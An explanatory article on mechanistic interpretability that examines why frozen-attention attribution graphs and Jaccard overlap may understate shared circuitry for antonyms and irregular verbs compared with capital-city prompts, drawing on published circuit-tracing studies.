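# Attention and feature circuits in language models: why some behaviours resist circuit-level explanation

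## Attention layers, MLP layers and feature circuits

A feature circuit is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one word. It shows the internal signals, or features, that contributed to the prediction and how strongly each acted on the others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, use these diagrams to check whether a model handles related prompts in the same way. For some prompts it seems to. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Thegraph contains one group of features for Texas and another that pushes the model towards naming a capital city. When Oakland replaced Dallas, the graph kept its shape, with California and Sacramento in place of Texas and Austin. Yet the same tools may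 show little in common between prompts asking for the opposites of "hot" and "big", or for the past tenses of "go" and "sing". One possible explanation is that most feature circuits describe the computation in a model's MLP layers but don't explain the behaviour of its attention layers.

Evidence for the capitals result comes from more than one pair of prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tests Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 100 prompts of this kind, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. An automated pipeline found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of them. Switching that group off made the right answer less likely, and doubling its strength made the right answer more likely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recovers the city-to-state step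 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from the model's own neurons, without learned features. All three groups held attention fixed while tracing, so their agreement supports the capital circuit but is not evidence about what attention contributes.

### Antonyms and inflection

Antonymy is the relation between words with opposite meanings (antonyms), such as "hot" and "cold". A speaker can't work out "cold" from the form of "hot" and has to know the pair.

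Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks grammar, such as number in nouns (cat, cats) or tense in verbs. Regular inflection follows a rule. English adds -ed for the past tense, so "walk" becomes "walked", and speakers can apply the rule to verbs they have never heard. Irregular inflection does not follow this rule. Some irregular verbs fall into loose families, like sing/sang and ring/rang, though "bring" becomes "brought". Others have a past form that looks nothing like the base, such as go/went.

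A model must memorise antonyms and irregular verbs pair by pair, which may partly explain why they share little circuitry. But it must also memorise state capitals, because no rule leads from Texas to Austin. If the capital prompts have a visible common step and the antonym prompts do not, memorisation cannot be the whole reason.

### How a transformer moves and transforms information

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) and outputs a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. At each token position it keeps a long vector that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel and call the residual stream. The vector starts out as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then reads from it, computes something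 and adds the result back:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything the earlier layers added. This makes it possible to ask how much one part of the model contributed to another.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms information within a single token position and has no access to other positions. In its simplest form, it multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In the Dallas prompt, the model predicts "Austin" at the token "is", so any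 information it uses about Dallas must come from an earlier position through attention.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Take one head and write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query for the current position, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. For each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it also computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The dot product of query and key gives a score. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head writes the weighted sum of the values after one more matrix, $W_O$:

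$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in each key vector, often 64 or 128, while the residual stream can have thousands. The weights $A_{ij}$ together form the head's attention pattern.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs. Substituting the definitions of query, key and value gives

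$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \,(W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

The first product, $W_Q^\top W_K$, belongs to the QK circuit, which determines the positions a head attends to. The second, $W_O W_V$, belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The current position influences which positions the head attends to, but not how the OV circuit transforms what the head reads from them.

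Elhage and colleagues observed a mistake in very small models that results from this separation. Suppose a single head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Its QK circuit links "in" and "at" back to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit's output doesn't depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at", the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and only other parts of the model can correct for this.

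In a model with many layers, the QK circuit acts on a residual stream to which earlier heads and MLP layers have added. An earlier layer can therefore influence the output through a later head either by supplying content for the head to copy or by changing where the head attends. Lindsey and colleagues suspected the second route in their antonym prompts, where "antonym" features seemed to affect "large" through QK circuits that their method does not trace.

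The practice of setting the QK circuit aside also goes back to the 2021 framework, which presents it as a thought experiment. One runs the model once to record every attention pattern, then runs it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and normalisation is left out as in that paper, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, which makes them easy to decompose.

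### Features, autoencoders and transcoders

MLP layers are harder to take apart, partly because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them. Sparse dictionary learning tries to undo the spreading. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for this kind of analysis, give the general form. An auxiliary network takes activations $h$ from one place in the model and computes

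$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\tilde{h}'$ should come as close as possible to a target $h'$ and $f$ keeps every entry of $z$ at zero or above. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, often 32 times or more, but training pushes most of its entries to zero on any given input. Each entry is a feature. It has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds, and a decoder vector, which is the direction in activation space that the feature adds to the output.

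The choice of target gives the different kinds of dictionary:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds the same activations it took in, so $h' = h$.
- A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. It stands in for the computation, where an SAE only describes a state.
- A cross-layer transcoder reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the output of the MLP there and in all later layers. The reconstruction of a given MLP layer is then the sum of contributions from every feature at or below it.

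The case for transcoders over SAEs comes from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. To connect an SAE feature before an MLP layer with one after it, a researcher has to go through all the neurons in between, and the strength of the connection changes with every input. Between two transcoder features at the same token position, the direct contribution is just

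$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

the activation of the earlier feature $i$ times the dot product of its decoder vector $d_i$ with the encoder vector $e_j$ of the later feature $j$. Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second is a property of the trained weights, so it is the same for "hot" as for "big". Interpretability did not seem to suffer: in a blind comparison the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and in 38 of 50 SAE features.

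People or language models name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, but the name can be wrong. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) describes a Gemma-2-2B feature that looks like a detector for the word "is" on the Dallas prompt alone. On other prompts it also responded to "the" and "as", most strongly just before the word "capital". Birardi and Paulo concluded that the feature promotes an upcoming "capital" rather than detecting "is". A claim that two prompts share a "capital" step depends on such labels being correct.

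### Component circuits, feature circuits and attribution graphs

Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation on some task, with computational units as nodes and the causal influences between them as edges. In a component circuit, the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers. Researchers find one by disabling or swapping components and measuring how much performance drops. For example, *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) reports several heads in layers 0 and 11 that take part in every setting tested, including irregular verbs, and whose removal sharply lowers performance. In a feature circuit, the units are features.

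The coarser units have the advantage of explicitly including attention heads. Their drawback is that a large component plays many unrelated roles across different texts, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing*. Two tasks that use the same head may therefore use it for different things, so a shared head is weaker evidence of a shared computation than a shared feature would be.

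An attribution graph is a feature circuit for a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, add error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from the features, tokens and error nodes before it. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between the two. These routes run through the residual stream and the OV circuits of attention heads, so the heads appear in the graph only as part of the edges.

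The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses a common setting, which keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%. A reader then typically works backwards from the predicted word and groups features with similar roles into "supernodes". In the Dallas graph, one path leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin".

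This is still a hypothesis about the real model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". However, this example is a chosen success, and the researchers estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

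### The Jaccard index

Comparing two prompts means comparing their graphs. The usual measure of circuit overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one circuit has 40 features, another has 50, and they share 15, their Jaccard index is $J = 15/(40 + 50 - 15) = 15/75 = 0.2$. The index runs from 0 for no shared units to 1 for identical sets. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses it to compare attribution graphs for the concepts of truthfulness and reasoning, prompt by prompt.

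The result depends on how the units were selected. In the antonym study, which used the same question in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the language-independent groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. How ties are broken also matters. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found a high overlap between sets of attention heads that fell to about 0.03 when the choice among equally scored heads was random. A low index can still be above chance, since two random sets of ten heads out of a thousand have an expected index of only about 0.005.

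Arora and colleagues count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, so a comparison between prompts of different lengths has to match units by identity and ignore where they fired. Even then, the Jaccard index counts only identical units as shared. The Dallas and Oakland graphs have the same layout, but the features for Texas and California are different, and each feature that appears in only one graph lowers the index. Two prompts can therefore have a modest index even when the model goes through the same steps on both.

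## What an attribution graph leaves out when attention is frozen

Attention heads appear in an attribution graph only within its edges, so a Jaccard index over the nodes does not show whether a model uses the same head for two prompts. How much this matters depends on how the method turns a head's contribution into an edge.

### How the method computes an edge

An edge in an attribution graph connects a source feature $s$ at position $j$ to a target feature $t$ at position $i$ in a later layer. The source adds $a_s d_s$, its activation times its decoder vector, to the residual stream at $j$. The target responds to the part of the stream at $i$ that lies along its encoder vector $e_t$. The edge weight is the share of that response that comes from $s$ without passing through another feature.

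Suppose first that only one attention layer lies between them and that $i$ and $j$ are different positions. Attention is then the only way for the source to reach the target, and each head $h$ applies its OV matrix and its frozen attention weight $A^h_{ij}$. Leaving out the normalisation factor, which is a constant here, the edge weight is

$$E_{s\to t} = \sum_h a_s\, A^h_{ij}\,\big(e_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)$$

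The product in brackets is the only part that doesn't depend on the prompt. It measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source's direction into the one the target responds to. Suppose the source has an activation of 4. A head with attention weight 0.9 and a bracket of 0.5 contributes 1.8, and another with attention weight 0.2 and a bracket of −0.5 contributes −0.4. The graph shows their sum as a single edge of weight 1.4.

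For the general case Ameisen and colleagues use a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the stream at the target for a small change at the source. When they differentiate, they hold the MLP outputs constant as well. This loses nothing, because the features that stand in for the MLP layers have edges of their own. The edge weight becomes

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top\, J^{\,\ell}_{j\to i}\, d_s^{\,\ell}, \qquad J^{\,\ell}_{j\to i} = \sum_{\text{paths } p}\ \prod_{k \in p} \pi_k$$

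The sum runs over $\ell$ because a cross-layer transcoder feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Each step $\pi_k$ of a path is either the identity, when the information stays where it is, or $A^h W_O^h W_V^h$, when head $h$ moves it. A path from $j$ to $m$ through head $h$ and then to $i$ through head $g$ therefore contributes $A^g_{im} A^h_{mj}\, W_O^g W_V^g W_O^h W_V^h$.

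Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the number of such paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. With 16 heads per layer and ten attention layers in between, there are $17^{10}$ ways to pick one head or none at each layer, or about two trillion, before counting the intermediate positions.

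Nobody computes an edge weight by listing every path from source to target. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a shortcut. The method injects the target's encoder vector as a gradient where the target reads the residual stream, runs one backward pass with the attention patterns detached, and multiplies the gradient that arrives at each source by what that source wrote. This gives the weight of every edge into the target, but it adds up all the paths, so it doesn't record which heads carried what.

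In return, the edges into a feature, plus a constant, add up exactly to the feature's value before the threshold. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) derives the same identity for an image generator, where freezing turns every attention block into a linear map plus a constant. But the sum is exact only given the observed attention patterns. This literature calls an edge a "direct effect", which can mislead because the effect may have passed through several heads.

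### The missing QK computation

The cost becomes visible if the attention pattern is allowed to vary. For a small change $\delta x$ in the stream, the output of a head changes by

$$\delta\,\text{head}_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \delta x_j \;+\; \sum_{j} \delta A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Frozen attention keeps the left-hand sum and drops the right-hand one, which contains every effect a feature has by changing where the head attends. The softmax makes the dropped part awkward to attribute, because positions compete:

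$$\delta A_{ij} = A_{ij}\Big(\delta s_{ij} - \sum_{m \le i} A_{im}\,\delta s_{im}\Big)$$

The weight on a position rises only if its score rises by more than the weighted average.

In a hypothetical example, a head at the last token can attend either to "hot" or to an uninformative opening token. Without an "opposite" feature, both scores are 0 and each token gets a weight of 0.5. The feature raises the score of "hot" to 2 and its weight to $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$. If the head promotes "cold" by ten times its attention weight on "hot", the push towards "cold" grows from 5 to 8.8. The attribution graph assigns all 8.8 to the edge from "hot" and has no edge showing that 3.8 of it depends on the "opposite" feature.

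Pruning can then remove such a feature altogether. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output. They take the absolute edge weights, scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1, and collect them in a matrix $N$. The influence of one node on another is the corresponding entry of

$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

which sums the strengths of all paths between them. A feature that acts only on attention patterns has no paths to sum. So a relation feature that was active on a hundred antonym prompts could be absent from all hundred pruned graphs.

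A small 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the attribution graph, paths lead to the output from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has hardly any influence. The researchers hypothesise that "National" contributes mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed.

Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally", which show that the name appeared earlier but not why the model picked that token. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in very small models, where an "induction head" attends to "Sally" because the token before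 it was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method is something of a step backwards in this respect.

Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers manually found three "correct answer" features that fire on the right option, and intervening on them affected the output. They could only conjecture how those features direct attention, and Kamath and colleagues later had to extend the method to find out.

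Older circuits built from whole heads have the same structure. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes one that GPT-2 small uses to complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Some heads copy a name to the output, and others suppress the repeated name, "Bob", by changing the copying heads' queries. A graph with frozen attention could include the copying of "Alice" but would omit the change in queries that rules out "Bob".

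None of this shows how common the problem is. Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on case studies where attention was not the interesting part of the computation. The capital-city graphs succeeded partly because of that choice.

The usual interventions don't expose this gap either, because Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention at its original values when they suppress or amplify a feature to test a graph. They note that this nearly guarantees the direct edges will pass, so the real test is whether the graph predicts effects further downstream. Under this procedure, suppressing an "opposite" feature could leave the answer unchanged even if the feature were essential for directing attention.

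Hanna and Ameisen had to let attention change to test whether features act through it. Their graphs for rhyming couplets, in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, contain features that fire near the end of a line, and the researchers suspected that these make the model attend to the end of the previous line. They suppressed the features, let the model recompute its attention, and picked the five heads whose attention to the previous line's end fell the most. Then they left the features alone and redirected only that attention to the start of the text. The researchers had selected examples on which the models rhymed correctly, and after this change the models rhymed far less often. Suppressing the features themselves caused a larger drop, to below 20% accuracy in all but the smallest model. At least part of the features' effect therefore seems to run through attention patterns, and the graph has no edge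 to represent that part.

### The OV computation inside the edges

In the acronym example, edges run from features for the word "Digital" to features that promote a "D" in the right place. Ameisen and colleagues interpret these edges as the OV circuits of attention heads writing a signal that MLP layers then amplify. The graph has nodes for the word and the letter but none for the step from one to the other.

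The French antonym prompt, which asks for the opposite of "petit", has the same gap. Its graph contains edges from "small" features to "large" features. The Anthropic researchers guessed that "opposite heads" were responsible but could not confirm it from the graph. Kamath and colleagues later traced these edges to a limited set of heads. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports a head of this kind in the small model Pythia-1b. That head maps a little over 60% of test words to their antonyms.

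A transcoder feature writes in only one direction, so it cannot write "cold" in response to "hot" and "small" in response to "big". An MLP layer therefore needs a different feature, or combination of features, for each answer. An attention head's OV circuit is a matrix, which can send different input directions to different outputs, so a single head could hold a whole list of word pairs. The list would probably be rough, because everything the head writes has to pass through 64 or 128 dimensions.

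A head can also stay the same while the features around it change completely. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps select answers to multiple-choice questions. On other texts, it also helped classify sentiment and follow a dialogue between two speakers. Its OV circuit copied content from the attended token each time, but the features that determined where it attended were disjoint between these cases. Luger and colleagues guess that the head has one general job, but they aren't fully convinced. If they are right, an index computed from those features would be 0 even though the tasks share a mechanism.

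Comparing the model's weights instead of its graphs can reveal only part of the shared structure, because the fixed dot products between decoder and encoder vectors cover only the route through the residual stream. The route through attention varies with the attention pattern, and Ameisen and colleagues leave it out of their basic version of these prompt-independent weights.

### A toy comparison of antonyms and capitals

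A made-up example illustrates the effect on the Jaccard index. Suppose every graph has six feature nodes after pruning, and the correct completions of the prompts are the opposites of "hot" and "big" and the capitals of the states containing Dallas and Oakland.

| Prompt | Template nodes | Relation nodes | Nodes for this item only |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposite of "hot" | "question about a word", "answer comes next" | none | "hot", "temperature", "cold", "say cold" |
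| opposite of "big" | "question about a word", "answer comes next" | none | "big", "size", "small", "say small" |
| capital for Dallas | "question about a place", "answer comes next" | "capital", "say a capital" | "Texas", "say Austin" |
| capital for Oakland | "question about a place", "answer comes next" | "capital", "say a capital" | "California", "say Sacramento" |

The two antonym graphs share only their template nodes, and the two capital graphs share their relation nodes as well:

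$$J_{\text{antonyms}} = \frac{2}{6+6-2} = 0.2, \qquad J_{\text{capitals}} = \frac{4}{6+6-4} = 0.5$$

Now suppose a single head turns "hot" into "cold" and "big" into "small". The head is part of the edge from "hot" to "cold" in one graph and part of the edge from "big" to "small" in the other. Both prompts use only this head for the mapping, so the overlap between their sets of heads is 1.

Adding a node for the head would not close the gap to the capitals. The antonym graphs would then have seven nodes each and share three, for an index of $3/11 \approx 0.27$. Suppose pruning had also removed two relation features, "opposite" and "antonym", because they act through the QK circuit. Restoring them gives nine nodes each and five shared, for an index of $5/13 \approx 0.38$. Across the two graphs, item-specific nodes still outnumber shared ones, eight to five. A real comparison that adds attention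 could therefore show only a modest rise in overlap even if attention carried out all the important computation.

An overlap of 1 between heads can mislead in the other direction, by seeming to support the attention explanation when it doesn't. The shared head might only copy "hot" and "big" to the last position, where separate MLP features look up the answers. Or the prompts might use the head for unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues describe a head that links the two parts of a year, the parts of a long word, and one line break to the previous one. A shared head supports the attention explanation only if it writes the antonym itself, or something close to it.

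### Memorised items as a rival explanation

Memorisation would be a simpler explanation for the irregular verbs. If MLP layers stored each form under its own features, two irregular prompts would share little apart from the template and perhaps a past-tense signal. The small overlap in the graphs would then be accurate, and tracing attention would not increase it.

The addition example in *Circuit Tracing* shows what such storage can look like. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, it uses what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features. One fires when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Another does the same for 7 and 8, and both feed into a more general feature for numbers ending in 5. The model needs the separate entries because a feature applies a threshold to a sum of its inputs, so one that is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3 must also be active for 1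 + 3 or 2 + 4. These lookup features are nodes in the graph whether or not attention is frozen. If "went" came from an MLP lookup, we would hope to find a feature that responds to "go" together with the past tense.

State capitals remain the difficulty for this account, since models memorise them too and the capital graphs still have visible relation features.

A model plausibly lacks a "say an antonym" feature because such a feature would have no particular class of words to promote. A "say a capital" feature promotes the names of capital cities, but "cold", "small" and "late" have nothing in common except that each is the opposite of something. This argument works less well for verbs, because past-tense forms are a class and a model could easily have a feature that promotes them. So if memorisation is the whole explanation, irregular verbs should share more with each other than antonyms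 do.

### Other limitations that can lower the overlap

Ameisen and colleagues also describe weaknesses in their graphs that are unrelated to attention, and several of these would lower a Jaccard index.

Feature splitting is the most serious problem for this purpose. It occurs when a dictionary has several narrow features where a reader would expect one broad one. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the transcoder got larger. The researchers work around this by grouping related features into supernodes, but they warn that different members of a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises. Two prompts with the same answer can therefore use different features to produce it, and the index counts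 them as unrelated.

Reconstruction errors also leave gaps in the graph. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, had a normalised error of 21.7%. On one prompt, a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the request were error nodes. An error node has no incoming edges and no interpretation, so comparing graphs cannot reveal a shared step that is part of the error.

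The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though an answer can depend on suppressing a feature. For example, to produce the irregular verb "went", a model may have to suppress the regular ending that would give "goed". If it suppressed the feature for that ending completely, the graph would not show it.

Finally, the transcoder may not compute things the way the model does. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The number of item-specific nodes, and therefore the index, changed even though the model was the same.

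These weaknesses affect every kind of prompt and could lower all the indices. They would explain why antonyms score lower than capitals only if they affected antonyms more, which would need to be measured.

### What each explanation predicts

Low overlap on its own doesn't favour any of these explanations, because all of them predict it. They differ in what should happen when researchers change the comparison or intervene on the model.

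| Explanation | What should be true if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Heads perform the mapping through their OV circuits | A few heads write the answer themselves. Disabling them harms many unrelated word pairs. Regular and irregular verbs can both have low overlap. | The shared heads only copy the original word. |
| Relation features act through QK circuits | Suppressing "opposite" features moves attention and changes the answer. The effect shrinks when attention is frozen. | The effect is the same with attention frozen. |
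| MLP layers store each item separately | The graphs contain lookup features for single items, and disabling one harms few other items. Regular verbs overlap more than irregular ones, and "sing" and "ring" more than "go" and "sing". | Adding attention reveals shared units that unrelated pairs depend on. |
| The dictionary splits features too finely | Overlap rises when researchers group features by meaning or use a smaller dictionary. | Overlap stays low after grouping. |
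| The dictionary misses the relevant step | Error nodes have more influence in antonym graphs than in capital graphs. | Error nodes matter equally in both. |

The first three explanations can also be true together. An "opposite" feature could make a head attend to "hot", the head could write a weak signal for "cold", and an MLP feature specific to that pair could amplify it. Disabling any one of these components would damage the answer, so an experiment that disables only the head, or only the MLP feature, would seem to support one explanation without ruling out the others.

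## Comparisons of circuit overlap across prompts and tasks

No published study seems to have measured feature-circuit overlap separately for antonyms, irregular verbs and capitals in the same model. There is therefore only indirect evidence that antonyms and irregular inflection share unusually little circuitry, and that attention is the reason.

The closest results for capitals and antonyms use different measures of overlap. On the capital prompts, Patel and colleagues looked for a group of features with the right meaning, so a Texas group on one prompt and a California group on another both counted, even if they shared no features. On antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues compared one word pair in three languages and counted only identical features as shared. Matching by meaning is much more lenient, so the choice of measure may explain part of the apparent contrast between capitals and antonyms.

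For irregular verbs, the closest study suggests more sharing. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* compares component circuits for several settings, including a basic one, one with irregular verbs and a complex one combining several difficulties. All settings share heads in layers 0 and 11. The irregular and complex settings also share many heads in layers 7 and 9, which the author attributes to memorised forms or finer rules of word formation. However, irregular forms help determine the answer in the complex setting too, so some sharing is expected. Because the study compares whole sets of prompts, it could also miss differences between individual verbs. If one head helped with "went" and another with "sang", both would belong to the irregular circuit, and the overlap between settings would not show that the two verbs use different heads.

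### Reuse within a task

A low index for antonyms would be surprising only if other behaviours scored higher. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) provides a baseline from six tasks and five models of up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science exam questions, hard science exam questions, and indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the Alice and Bob example.

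For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani scored every unit by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. The task circuit $S$ consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits $C_i$. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that lies inside the task circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They calculated it for attention heads and MLP layers, for single neurons, and, in Gemma-2-2B, for SAE features. They also switched circuits off to see whether a task loses more accuracy without its own circuit than without another task's. The last column of the table gives that difference for Gemma-2-2B, as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.

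| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse within a task | Extra accuracy lost without the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 234 | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 2–41%, 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

Feature reuse was 2–5% on Boolean logic and the science questions, 22% on IOI, 29% on the colour questions and 41% on addition. Even on addition, where every prompt requires the same operation, most of an example's features fell outside the shared set. Given these results, low overlap between two antonym prompts would be normal.

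Much of the near-perfect reuse of components follows from the size and makeup of the circuits. A component circuit in Gemma-2-2B has 24 units, and on addition an average of 23.7 of them were MLP layers, so attention heads barely affect the comparison. The model has only 26 MLP layers, so any two sets of 24 MLP layers share at least 22 and have an index of at least $22/26 \approx 0.85$.

Heads that recur across tasks may have little to do with any particular task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three heads. One of these heads sent 7.9 times more attention to the opening token than to the body of the prompt. The other two attended to task-relevant tokens in every task. Earlier work found that IOI and a task about coloured objects share 78% of their heads in GPT-2 Medium, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani object that such a comparison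 can't distinguish a shared algorithm from heads that every task needs. If finding the antonyms of "hot" and "big" depends on the same head, addition might depend on it too, so a claim about antonyms needs an unrelated task as a control.

### Low reuse when attention can vary

Feature reuse was low even though these feature circuits differ from attribution graphs in two ways that matter for the attention explanation. First, the SAEs reconstruct the residual stream after each layer, so their features can represent what both attention heads and MLP layers have written. Second, Li and Subramani's main scoring method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), uses ordinary gradients, which include a unit's effect on where later heads attend.

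A repeat of the analysis used relevance patching (RelP), which freezes attention patterns as an attribution graph does. If freezing were the main cause of low reuse, RelP should have found much less reuse than EAP-IG. At the neuron level, median reuse across models and tasks was 4.5% with RelP and 3.9% with EAP-IG. In Gemma-2-2B, the reuse scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.92, although RelP found less reuse overall, especially for components.

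This test is imperfect because RelP also freezes normalisation and treats activation functions differently. The neuron circuits that the two methods find for the same task have a Jaccard index of only 0.16, and none of the six tasks resembles antonymy. Still, low overlap between fine-grained units seems to be common whether or not attention can vary, so the attention explanation is only useful if antonym circuits overlap less than circuits for other relations under the same method.

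In these data, the explanation has its best support on indirect object identification (IOI). When Li and Subramani switched off the 256 features that at least half of the examples shared, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they switched off each example's top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats, which makes the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between examples.

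If Gemma-2-2B relies on name-copying heads as GPT-2 small does, those heads could work the same way across examples even though the features that matter differ. Antonyms might follow the same pattern. The analogy is limited, though, because the model can copy the right name from the IOI prompt, but a question about the opposite of "hot" doesn't contain "cold".

### Variation between repeated extractions

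Two runs of a circuit-finding method often return different circuits for the same task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this on a copying task. The model reads five random words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They used ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections between heads and MLP layers one at a time wherever doing so barely changes the output. They ran it three times on each of five Pythia models for each of four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, drawing new words each time, which gave 75 circuits for the same task.

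The table shows the average Jaccard index between circuits from the same frequency band. Each edge is a connection between two components.

| Model | All edges | Attention edges | MLP edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.699 | 0.925 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.478 | 0.715 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.552 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.421 | 0.536 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.456 |

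Attention edges were less stable than MLP edges in every model. If two circuits of equal size have a Jaccard index of $J$, each shares a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of its edges with the other. In Pythia-410m, this fraction was 51% for attention edges and 71% for MLP edges.

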